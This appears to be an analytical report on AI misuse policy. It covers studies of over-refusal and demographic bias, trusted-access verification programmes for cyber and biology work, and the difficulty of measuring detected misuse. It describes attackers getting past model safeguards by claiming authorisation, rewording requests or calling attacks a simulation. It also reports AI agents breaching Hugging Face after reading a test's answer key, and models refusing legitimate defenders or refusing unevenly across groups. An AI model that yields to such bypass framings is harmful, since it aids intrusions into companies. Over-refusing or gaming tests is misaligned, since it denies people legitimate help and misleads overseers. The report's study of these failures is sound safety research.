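*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of prompts. Each set contains a clearly harmless, an ambiguous and a clearly malicious version of one task, plus four rewordings of the ambiguous version. On average, models answered all five wordings of the ambiguous request safely in 53% of the sets and all five unsafely in 21%. In the remaining 25%, the answers switched between safe and unsafe even though the task and apparent purpose stayed the same, which would happen less often if the models were responding to purpose.

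Part of the trouble was that some models failed to apply judgements they could make. Uppaal and colleagues showed each model the ambiguous prompts that it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of answer would be appropriate. Some models, notably GPT-5.4, often correctly identified that the request called for a limited answer or a refusal, yet they had given unsafe detail anyway, much as Claude did in the dating apps. An automatic grader scored the answers, and it disagreed with human raters most on the ambiguous prompts, so small differences between models mean little.

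Honest users whose requests look harmful often get poor answers at first. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 398 requests of this kind. In one, a student on a social media marketing course asks how to impersonate a public figure. For each request, the researchers listed harmless information that would meet the user's real need, then measured how much of it the models supplied.

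| What the user did | Share of the checklist supplied, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Sent the request alone | 10.5–37.6% |
| Stated the harmless purpose in the first message | 25.1–72.1% |
| Explained the purpose over several messages | 37.0–75.2% |
| Objected or rephrased without explaining | 15.3–49.6% |

Explanations clearly affected the models' answers, but none of the models could check whether an explanation was true, and a liar could have sent the same sentences. Zheng and colleagues also scored the most harmful answer in each conversation from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as harmful. After explanations, the average score rose from 1.4 to 2.7 for GPT-5.4 and from 1.5 to 3.9 for Qwen3-Next-80B, a Chinese open-weight model. Part of the increase came from the conversations being longer, because the averages also rose to 2.1 and 3.3 in longer conversations where the user explained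 nothing.

In other tests, models refused more often when users explained themselves. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend computer networks against professional attackers. Every prompt came from a legitimate defender, so every refusal was a mistake. The three models tested, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet refusing the most at 19.5%. They refused 43.8% of requests to make a system more secure and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware.

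Prompts that mentioned authorisation, for instance by saying that the user was on the defending team, were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the rest. When the researchers removed the mention from those prompts and changed nothing else about the task, the rate fell to 13.7%. Prompts that combined a claim of authorisation with a word such as "exploit" or "payload" had the highest refusal rate, 50%, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten of them, so that figure is very uncertain. The refusal counts are also too high overall, because the counting software labelled 50% of a checked sample as refusals, while human readers labelled only 35%.

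*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found a similar effect in four small open-weight models. Adding a claim of professional authority to harmless questions made the models refuse more often, but the increase was much smaller in German than in French. This difference suggests that the models were not carefully judging whether users were telling the truth.

A model might reasonably ignore a claim if anyone can easily make it. Holding a claim against the user makes sense only if malicious users make it more often than honest ones do. That may be true of some phrases people use to get past safeguards, but Campbell and colleagues had no attackers' prompts to compare with the defenders'. Their results differ from those of Zheng and colleagues, perhaps because the models were of different ages, or because a sentence about a marketing course explains more than the words "blue team"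 do.

Models can consider a user's circumstances as well as the user's claims. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested requests for help in getting around a rule. When the help involved no dangerous knowledge, models helped 7.1% of users if the rule was sound and 40.4% if it was unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The rate rose from 1.4% to 50.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 4.3% to 64.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Overall, about 60% of the users with a good reason still got no help.

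On some subjects, models don't seem to try to distinguish legitimate users from malicious ones. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 refused every one of its dual-use biology prompts, while DeepSeek R1 refused none outright. Refusing every prompt is what one would expect from a rule based on content, and it treats vaccine researchers and weapon-makers alike.

These experiments are a poor test of whether context can reveal a user's purpose, because the models had no account history and no way to check a target or an employer. They do support the sceptic's narrower claim that purpose is hard to infer from a single request. They also suggest that current models often react to wording in ways that have little to do with purpose.

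### Intent, risk and breach

Discussions of misuse often run together three judgements that need different evidence.

| Judgement | What the company asks | Whether it needs the user's purpose | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring intent | What did this user want to achieve? | Yes | A closer investigation |
| Estimating risk | How much harm could this answer do, given everyone likely to ask for it? | Only as an average over users | Blocking the request or giving a weaker answer |
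| Proving a breach | Did this user do something the rules forbid? | Only if the rule forbids a purpose | A ban |

Even when honest and malicious users send the same request, a company can estimate the risk of answering it from how often each kind of user sends it and how much the answer would help them. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of cyber safeguards, scores an answer by how much it reduces the effort still needed to use it in an attack. By that measure, an explanation of a software flaw would normally score lower than a working exploit, whoever asked for it. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), part-funded by the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes judging requests by how they affect the balance between attack and defence instead of by their topic. The drawback is that everyone who sends a risky request gets the same treatment,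 including the administrator who owns the network.

A high risk is not a breach, however. A company that banned people on risk alone would ban virologists for studying viruses. Bad intent isn't necessarily a breach either. A user who writes that they want revenge on a former employer and then asks for help with a CV may well intend harm, but hasn't used the model to cause it.

A ban should rest on a breach or at least a reasonable suspicion of one, which is now enough under Anthropic's policy. For intent-based rules, this seems to bring back the original difficulty of showing the user's purpose. In practice, the company can often show facts that make the purpose plain. The dating app studio told its users that they were talking to people when they were mostly talking to software. The procurement manager concealed where the goods were going. Investigators could establish both facts without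 knowing how the people involved justified their actions to themselves. Courts routinely infer intent from what people do in the same way.

Anthropic had no such facts about the venom and toxin projects, so it relied on its regional rule instead. This did not settle whether the research was dangerous.

Companies can also write rules so that a breach is easier to prove. To enforce a ban on "deceptive apps", a reviewer must judge what counts as deception. If the rule is instead that an app must tell its users they are talking to AI, the reviewer only has to look at the app. This approach doesn't work for every harmful purpose. For example, no simple fact separates a defensive study of a pathogen from an offensive one.

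### Judging users by country or employer

When requests are ambiguous, companies will be tempted to give more weight to who is asking. Anthropic argues that safe access to dual-use biology will require "account and institutional signals" that help establish whether a user is legitimate. Such signals are informative, since a proposal to make a virus more transmissible is more worrying from a military institute than from a children's hospital.

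The information is usually too weak to decide a case, though. Suppose that one biologist in 1,000 works on weapons in one country, and one in 10,000 elsewhere. A biologist from the first country is ten times as likely to be a weapons researcher, but a company that excluded all biologists there would turn away 999 harmless scientists for each weapons researcher. The weapons researcher might also be the best equipped to get back in, because a state could pay for relays and false identities.

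Evidence from research policy suggests that restrictions may affect harmless users most. *The Securitization of Science* compared how far different fields had retreated from international collaboration as US research security policy tightened. The steepest declines, of 8 to 24 percentage points, were in psychology, nursing, dentistry, other health professions and neuroscience. Fields closest to dual-use work retreated less because researchers there changed partners or reworded their papers and continued. People with the most to gain from a restricted resource will work hardest to keep it, and this could easily be true of AI models too, although access to them may not follow the same pattern.

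Models may also treat users differently without being instructed to. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested models by placing short user biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer almost 11% of the time when the biography described a less educated, non-native English speaker, compared with 3.6% without a biography. It withheld answers about nuclear power, weapons, anatomy and other subjects from users described as less educated and from Iran or Russia. GPT-4 refused less educated, non-native English speakers only 0.03% of the time, so safety training does not inevitably produce this bias.

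Those models are now old, but newer ones still vary a good deal. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) asked models political questions with a user biography attached. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of them and GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4%. The older, smaller Llama 3.1 8B refused 34.6% when the biography suggested the user was conservative, 1.6 times its rate for liberals. Its refusal rate differed even more between users of different races.

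How a user reveals their identity can affect a model's refusals as much as the identity itself. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, gave two small open-weight models the same tasks from users who either stated their race or nationality or wrote their instructions in a matching dialect. Refusals became more common when a user said he was Black, but fell almost to zero when the instructions were in African American English or Singaporean English. The researchers wrote the dialect prompts, so real speakers might get different results. Still, a model that was assessing the user would have no reason to treat a stated identity and a matching dialect so differently.

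In all three studies, the questions stayed the same and nothing suggested that any of the users meant harm, so the differences in refusals were errors. A company that used such judgements in its account reviews would repeat those errors in its bans. A user's country or employer is easier to defend as a reason to look at an account than as evidence that the user has broken a rule. Companies could test their human and automated reviewers by changing only the country or employer in a case file and checking whether the decision changes.

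## Verifying users before giving them access

A company that can't infer a user's purpose from a request can instead find out who the user is before deciding which requests to allow. In a trusted access programme, the company gives verified users capabilities that it withholds from the public. For example, an administrator who wants a network scanning script would prove their identity, describe their job and agree to test only systems they have permission to test. The company's safeguards would then block fewer of their requests.

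A request from a verified user is less likely to come from an attacker, even though the request itself reveals no more about the user's intent. Suppose one in ten members of the public who ask for a certain exploit is an attacker, compared with one in 1,000 verified users who ask for it. The company could then reasonably refuse members of the public and help verified users, even if their requests were identical.

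### Defenders blocked by safeguards

OpenAI launched its programme in February 2026 and acknowledged in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that restrictions meant to prevent harm had got in the way of honest security work. In August, many defenders still faced high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

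The best-known case is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on one of its servers, collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. AI agents carried out the whole attack. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the agents ran on OpenAI's models and read the answer key to a test of hacking skills.

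Hugging Face's staff wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and exploit code. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which they ran on Hugging Face's own computers. The analysis took hours, when it would usually have taken days.

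Hugging Face doesn't name the models that failed, or say whether the models refused the requests or separate classifiers blocked them. DeepLearning.AI's article identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. If that's right, the block on Fable was probably a mistake by Anthropic's own standards, since Anthropic classes analysing logs and taking malware apart as benign in its published categories for Fable 5.

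When Hugging Face was attacked, OpenAI's verification programme was five months old and Anthropic had a simpler version of its current one. Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, therefore overstated the problem when she argued afterwards that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way around the safeguards (SecureWorld, *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*). Even so, these programmes are little help in an emergency to an organisation that hasn't already joined. Anthropic now aims to decide the simplest applications within two days, but the Hugging Face attacker needed only a weekend.

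Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers, which also keeps stolen credentials and attack data inside the organisation.

### How the cybersecurity programmes work

OpenAI's programme is now called Daybreak. Both companies sort applicants into tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for |
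|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches |
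| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security testing and research into new flaws |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires individuals to show government photo ID, and they may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants must describe their security work and declare that they have certain protections in place, such as multi-factor authentication.

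For Red Team Access, an organisation also has to show that it does offensive testing. A small firm without industry accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent client reference or similar document. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. It reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

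An organisation seeking access first fills in an intake form, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Persona, an identity verification company, then checks that the business is genuine, and OpenAI decides which tier it qualifies for. After approval, an administrator must still turn on access for particular users or projects.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often models completed requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together, under different levels of access. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, which removes the separate screening system, so the model's own training was enough to make it refuse nearly all of them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers through Daybreak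 Red, completed 95.0%.

One request was for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the browser's cookies. Both penetration testers and thieves could use such a tool. Once GPT-5.6-Cyber writes such tools on request, much of the protection against misuse depends on whether OpenAI has approved the right people.

Approved users still face some restrictions. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent, and its biology safeguards stay on. It also requires participants to let it keep their conversations so that its staff can review automated flags. Some organisations with an existing exemption from data retention can keep it.

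Both companies limit approved users to internal work by default, which helps stop them from reselling their access to others. A security firm needs separate approval from Anthropic to use the programme for clients, and even then the clients may not prompt the model themselves.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI can remove individuals from Daybreak for turning off required security settings, and they must verify their identity again to return. They keep an ordinary ChatGPT account in the meantime. Restricting special access gives a company an option between doing nothing and banning the user, and it can reasonably do so on weaker evidence because a mistake harms the user less than a wrongful ban would.

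Verification can also make violations easier to prove. OpenAI makes an organisation's answers on the intake form part of its contract. If a firm lied about its work, OpenAI could hold it to those answers without having to prove how the firm intended to use the model.

### Fable, Mythos and the biology programmes

Anthropic gives verified users Mythos, the version of Fable with fewer safeguards, while OpenAI trained a separate model for its top tier. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the first pair, in June 2026, it gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*. Security teams and life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes.

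Fable's stricter safeguards seem to lower its performance only slightly on some scientific work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of AI agents on research tasks. The gap would probably be much wider on tasks that the safeguards are designed to block.

Working biologists have noticed the restrictions more. In August 2026, Fable still blocked professional questions about biology and drug development, as Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* acknowledges, so these researchers had to use the weaker Opus models. At the time, Anthropic was setting up a programme with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos. The programme was still invite-only in September, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), but researchers can now apply.

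OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things. It concedes that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

When biologists request access, it makes sense to check their institution, because their requests reveal little about their purpose and a laboratory's controls can limit what any one scientist does. But this helps only if the institution itself is trustworthy. A scientist in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, could have truthfully given their name, their employer and a description of their own research.

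### Identity checks on ordinary accounts

Companies can also ask for identification from users who haven't applied for anything. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that users may see a request when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine platform checks, or as part of other safety and compliance measures. Anthropic doesn't publish the exact triggers. Doing so would help people avoid them.

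Users need a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a selfie. Anthropic rejects photocopies, digital IDs and student cards. Many failures have innocent causes, such as a blurry photo or an expired document, so users get several attempts and can then ask staff for help. Anthropic doesn't say what happens to an account if the user never passes.

Anthropic says it may ban users even after they pass verification, for reasons including repeated violations, being under 18 and having opened the account from an unsupported location. Banned users can appeal.

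An innocent user under suspicion may find it easier to prove their identity than their purpose. Identity checks could also seriously hinder someone running thousands of fake accounts. If Anthropic had checked every account in Alibaba's distillation campaign, the operators would have needed thousands of willing people or convincing forgeries. Identity checks are a much weaker defence against an attacker who needs only one account.

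### How verification fails

A verified account is more useful to a thief than an ordinary one because whoever controls it can get the model to do more. OpenAI therefore gave existing individual members until 1 October 2026 to register a physical security key, a small device that holds a login secret nobody can copy. In Anthropic's Defense Access tier, API keys currently expire within seven days, and Anthropic will not allow them from 15 December 2026.

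A seven-day limit would have helped in the ShinyHunters case, in which attackers used one victim's stolen key for about three weeks, but attackers can still do a lot of damage in seven days. Neither measure helps much if malware has taken over a verified user's computer while they are signed in.

False documents are another weakness. A forger can alter an ID, and a criminal or a government can register a company and wait a year before applying for access. Selfies and background checks make such deception harder. But the North Koreans whom Anthropic found in remote jobs had already fooled their employers, who usually learn far more about a person than an AI company does.

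Verification systems can also fail without any fraud. OpenAI found a technical problem in its verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue users and asked them to reapply. It has not said how many users were affected or whether any had misused their access.

An organisation that passes a check may still have dishonest people in it. In its two higher tiers, Anthropic requires background checks and lets organisations add only members of the team named in the application. Defense Access is looser, since on the Team plan it applies to every user in the organisation, including people whose jobs have nothing to do with security.

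The hardest failure to prevent is approving someone who has genuine credentials but intends harm. The ShinyHunters attacker who claimed to have collected bug bounties could have offered them as evidence of honest work, and Anthropic considers bug bounty profiles. Once approved, such a person may be harder to detect than an ordinary attacker, because honest penetration testers routinely send suspicious requests.

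The best evidence would be proof that the owner of each target had agreed to the test. Anthropic asks organisations' internal red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance, but the applicant provides this confirmation. Even so, an attacker who has given a real name has more to fear from the police, which may deter a criminal in a country with working courts but would do little to deter someone working for a foreign intelligence service.

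Verification also can't prevent harm that no user intended, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI warns that models with fewer safeguards carry risks from "misuse or misalignment". A misaligned model may pursue aims its user doesn't share. The company encourages Daybreak customers to use a mode that reviews an agent's riskier actions before they run.

An imperfect check can still be worthwhile. Suppose a programme has 10,000 applicants, ten of them attackers and the rest defenders, and its check stops 80% of the attackers but wrongly rejects 5% of the defenders. It would admit about 9,490 defenders and two attackers, and turn away about 500 defenders. Blocking everyone would stop the last two attackers but would also refuse the other 9,490 defenders. Whether blocking everyone would be worth it depends on what the unlocked model can do, which is a good reason for stricter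 checks in the higher tiers.

### Privacy

Verification requires people to give sensitive documents to a company they may have no reason to trust. Anthropic says that Persona holds the IDs and selfies, and that Anthropic doesn't train models on them and looks at them only when necessary, such as to review an appeal. Anthropic may still have to disclose them in response to valid legal demands.

These limits protect better against misuse by Anthropic than against theft. Persona also checks businesses for OpenAI, so a breach at Persona could affect customers of both companies. The programmes tie a person's legal name to stored records of their security work, which could be dangerous for a researcher who investigates their own government's spyware. Such a researcher can avoid the programmes and accept more refusals, but would risk losing access to an ordinary account by refusing an identity check.

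### Independent researchers and foreigners

Independent researchers can join both programmes, but only in the lowest tier. OpenAI keeps standard safeguards on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, for Daybreak Blue users, and individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red. A skilled person who finds software flaws alone therefore faces the standard safeguards on these models, while an employee of an approved company may get looser ones.

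The companies can reply that an organisation has more to lose than an individual and can supervise its staff. That is a fair reason to be stricter with individuals at the highest tiers, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous any particular researcher is. OpenAI has also committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and other support for people protecting essential services in the US and elsewhere, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. The money should help a small water company more than a freelance researcher whom the rules exclude.

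Foreign applicants face different obstacles. Daybreak isn't available in every region. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment, whether someone could force it to hand over access, and whether its main customers are military, intelligence or police agencies. After the US restrictions of June 2026, DIGIT reported that a group of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, while Anthropic was still working with officials to restore access for foreign partners.

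It is reasonable for Anthropic to consider whether a government could compel a security firm, since even an honest firm may be unable to refuse its own government. Anthropic also says that access isn't only for Americans. Project Glasswing expanded to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, and *Expanding Project Glasswing* promises that future expansions will include organisations overseas. But this does little to help a hospital in a country the company doesn't serve. Its security staff would have to use an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did, and attackers in the same country could use one too.

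### Private companies as judges

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a further worry, that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. These decisions affect competition as well as safety. Anthropic sells its own security product, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2, but it doesn't yet accept applications from other firms that want to let their customers prompt its models with the relaxed safeguards. The restriction has a plausible safety reason, since Anthropic hasn't verified those customers, but it also protects Anthropic's own product.

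OpenAI has accepted part of the objection. It says in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it isn't practical or appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promises clear, objective criteria that it will automate over time. Anthropic relies partly on outside credentials such as industry accreditations and professional certificates, so it isn't the only judge of who counts as a security tester.

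In practice, both companies keep a lot of discretion. One of OpenAI's criteria is an applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is hard to measure objectively. Its support staff can't overturn a failed identity check or give details of the checks behind it. Written reasons and an independent appeal would partly answer the objection, although detailed reasons might teach impostors how to pass.

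Governments could take over some decisions about who gets access. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that governments are underprepared for dangerous AI capabilities, and that systems for biosecurity assurance should be in place before models become more capable in biology. A public authority would be more accountable than a company, at least to its own citizens. But the US government's role in reviewing Specialized Access gives one country influence over who may use the strongest tools to test power grids and banks in other countries. Moving decisions from companies to governments could therefore make exclusion worse for foreigners.

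## Measuring how much misuse is caught

Classifiers, bans and identity checks all burden honest users, so it matters how much misuse they stop, but nobody knows. A company can't calculate its detection rate for live operations without knowing how many took place, and it can't count the ones it missed because they look like ordinary use.

The number of banned accounts doesn't measure what share of misuse a company catches, because it can rise while detection gets worse. If a company bans 500 of 1,000 malicious accounts one year and 1,000 of 4,000 the next, its bans double but its detection rate falls from 50% to 25%. A fall in bans is just as hard to interpret, since attackers may have left or learned to avoid detection.

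### Test results and live operations

A company can calculate a detection rate on a test set because the attacks in it are already labelled. Such rates are useful for comparing classifiers. They don't carry over to live operations, partly because a test includes only attacks its designers thought of, while a real attacker can keep changing approach until something works.

Tests also tend to count requests or conversations, but the harm comes from whole operations. An operation may still get enough answers to succeed when a classifier blocks 90% of its requests. A detector that flags only 5% of those requests may expose the whole operation if the company investigates a flag.

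Misuse can count as "caught" when the model refuses a request, a detector flags the account, staff ban it, or staff ban it before it does any harm. The last is the hardest to establish. Anthropic can often see an influence operation while its operators are still planning it, but it can't see what happens to the content after it leaves Claude, so it relies on outside research and other platforms' data to find out.

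### What attackers' own logs show

Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex leave records of their sessions on the computers they run on. Security researchers sometimes recover these records from attackers, which lets them study operations that the AI companies may never have noticed.

In June 2026, researchers at the security research group OALABS received logs from a friend whose server an intruder had been using to attack other organisations. The logs covered more than 1,000 agent sessions and the breach of at least 14 companies. According to OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, safeguards blocked the intruder only ten times (nine times in Claude and once in Codex), or at most about once per 100 sessions. The intruder described the work as authorised security testing and could usually get past a block by rewording the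 request.

Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that most of the blocks came when the intruder asked how to profit from data the models had already helped to steal. The intruder eventually got a list of suggestions, but the logs don't show whether any of them made money. OALABS also ran into several blocks when it used Claude to build a tool for analysing the logs.

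However, the ten blocks in 1,000 sessions don't measure how much misuse was detected, because the logs show when a safeguard interrupted the intruder but not whether one flagged the account for review. The intruder was also using a copy of a web developer's Claude installation, so a reviewer might have found months of honest work in the same account. The models were at least a generation behind the newest ones, and newer safeguards might have done better.

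In August 2026, Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, published a study of logs from a variety of attackers who had used several vendors' AI tools, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The researchers found that safeguards gave little protection on any platform, and that users could often get past them just by claiming to own the target or have permission to test it. In one case, a model built a working attack tool before objecting strongly to it.

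Some refusals held. A model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, and declined to make a fake form to collect passwords. But the same user got help with other attacks in other conversations. Cisco Talos doesn't say how many attackers' logs it examined in total, so its findings can't be turned into a rate either.

The logs of a ransomware group called Aur0ra show that even counting the victims is difficult. The group used Cursor, a coding assistant owned by SpaceX that can run several companies' models. Gambit Security, an Israeli firm, found a server that the group had accidentally exposed and reviewed 28 chat sessions, according to Reuters' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (2026). The hackers got an agent to carry out hundreds of malicious operations by calling them a simulation. Most of the agent's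 commands failed at first, though some worked after revision, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*.

Reuters counted at least seven breached companies, while Gambit's study covers ten victims between 8 April and 26 May 2026. CloudSEK, another security firm, found that one Aur0ra affiliate had targeted more than 20 organisations between April and July. Only four had appeared on the site where Aur0ra names its victims, so a count based on that site would have missed over 80% of the affiliate's targets, although some of those attacks may have failed.

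The Gambit and CloudSEK reports don't independently confirm each other, because both firms apparently worked from the same exposed directory (Markovic, 2026, *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work*). The security company Sophos also recovered Cursor records, in late August. It found that agents had gained administrative control of some victims' networks, and that three of those victims later appeared on Aur0ra's site. People still carried out the initial break-ins and launched the ransomware.

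Gambit described a larger campaign, which Sela (2026) reconstructed in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* from a server the attacker had used to prepare and run the attacks. Between 10 and 15 September, the attacker launched 105 attack projects and compromised at least 27 companies, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Records survived for only 48 of the projects, so a complete count was impossible even with access to the attacker's own server.

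### Who is missing from the logs

These samples contain only attackers who were careless enough to expose their records. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos confirmed this about his group's sample in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*. The intruder in the OALABS case asked Claude to edit a CV with the intruder's full name and education history. Attackers who protect their records better may also be better at avoiding an AI company's detectors, in which case the logs make detection look easier than it is.

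But the logs also leave out people whom safeguards stopped early. If 100 people try to use a model for hacking and 80 give up after a refusal, researchers will mostly find logs from the 20 who persisted. The safeguards would then seem hardly to work, even though they had stopped four people in five. The recovered logs are good evidence that some attackers can do serious damage despite the safeguards, but weak evidence of how many can.

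Security firms have a commercial interest in these findings, since weak AI safeguards give customers a reason to buy other protection. Biasini's advice to companies was "Don't trust model guardrails", and Sela recommends a faster "security stack". Some of their evidence is easier to trust than their advice, because Reuters itself reviewed data from the Aur0ra case, and Sela checked the agents' claims against stolen data on the server and card-stealing scripts on victims' websites. AI companies have the opposite interest, because reporting many operations they stopped makes their enforcement look effective.

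### How long misuse lasts

The time between the first misuse and a ban is easier to measure than a detection rate, but companies seldom publish both dates, so the available dates often give only a minimum or maximum. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, which helps narrow the estimates for some of them.

| Case | Dates or duration given | What they imply |
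|---|---|---|
| ShinyHunters, one stolen Claude key | Attackers used it for roughly three weeks | About three weeks of misuse |
| Hacktivist attacking European political parties | Campaign ran on stolen keys for a month | About a month of misuse |
| Russian drone swarm | Work began in mid-May 2026, and the ban came by the end of August | At most about 15 weeks to a ban |
| False claims about Moldova's president | Published before the vote on 28 September 2025, and the ban came in December or later | At least nine weeks to a ban |
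| French advertising company's fake news sites | Coordinated articles on 11 September 2025, and the ban came in December or later | At least 11 weeks to a ban |
| Attacks on online retailers | Began in July 2026 and were still running on 22 September | At least seven weeks of misuse |

The first two durations may not have ended with a ban, since the owner of a stolen key can cancel it. The Moldovan and French minimums rest on the assumption that the operators were already using Claude when they published the material. If so, Anthropic removed the Moldovan account only after the election that its user had tried to influence. Anthropic says it acted early against the French network, before it had built a real audience, but the network had already published at least 8,913 articles.

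How soon a ban must come to prevent harm depends on the type of misuse. Anthropic describes an intruder who went from a stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A ban the next day would have been too late for that victim. A weapons project may take months, so a ban after several weeks can still prevent most of the work.

The share of malicious operations a company catches depends on how long they last as well as on how good its detectors are. If a company has a 3% chance of catching an active operation on any given day, it will catch about 60% of those that last 30 days but only 3% of those that last one day. As AI makes attacks faster, the share caught could fall even if the detectors stay just as good.

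Published times also leave out operations that nobody has caught. If ten operations start on the same day and a company bans four of them after two weeks, its average time to a ban will be two weeks, even if the other six continue for a year. The share of operations banned within a fixed period would be a fairer measure, but calculating it again requires knowing how many operations there were.

### Estimating what two companies both missed

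If two companies look for the same operations, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of the total number of operations. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count fish. They mark the fish they catch, release them, and check how many fish in a second catch are marked.

As an illustration, one AI company finds 40 operations, another independently finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second company has found 12 of the first company's 40 operations, or 30%. If it has also found 30% of all operations, there must be 30 / 0.3 = 100 in total. In general,

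total ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each company found and m is the number that both found. Together, the companies found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different operations, so both missed about 42. Because the overlap is so small, chance alone could easily put the true total anywhere between about 75 and 145.

The method assumes that the second company is no more likely to find an operation the first has found than one the first has missed. This is probably false, because a careless operator is easier for both companies to catch. In the extreme case, there might be another 200 operations so well hidden that neither company could find them. The companies would have the same lists of 40 and 30 with an overlap of 12, so the formula would still give 100 instead of the true total of 300. The first company would think it had caught 40% of operations when it had caught only 13%.

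Shared intelligence also increases the overlap. If four of the second company's 30 operations came from the first company's tips, it found 26 by itself, and only eight of those were on the first company's list. The estimate then rises to 40 × 26 / 8 = 130. For example, the Kenyan influence operation that OpenAI pointed out to Anthropic should not count as an independent discovery. Two companies that read the same public report on an attacker can also increase the overlap, even if they never talk to each other.

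Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If the companies fail to match four of the 12 operations they both found, the overlap falls to eight and the estimate rises to 150. Counting operations that used only one company's models also raises the estimate, because the other company had no chance of finding them. The calculation therefore makes sense only for operations that used both companies' models. For those, careless operators and shared tips probably make the estimate too low, unless the companies are very bad at matching cases.

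Published threat reports don't contain the data needed to estimate how much misuse companies catch, because they cover only selected cases. If an operation is missing from Anthropic's report, the company may have caught it and chosen not to publish it.

### What an outside auditor would need

To learn what a company misses, an auditor would have to examine accounts that the company hasn't flagged. Malicious accounts are rare, so a simple random sample would contain very few. The auditor could instead review a larger share of the more suspicious accounts and scale up the results. The following example uses invented numbers for a company with 10 million accounts.

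| Group | Accounts | Accounts reviewed | Malicious accounts found | Estimated total in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the company | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Not flagged, some suspicious signs | 90,000 | 900 | 9 | 900 |
| Not flagged, no suspicious signs | 9.9 million | 5,000 | 0 | 0 to about 5,900 |

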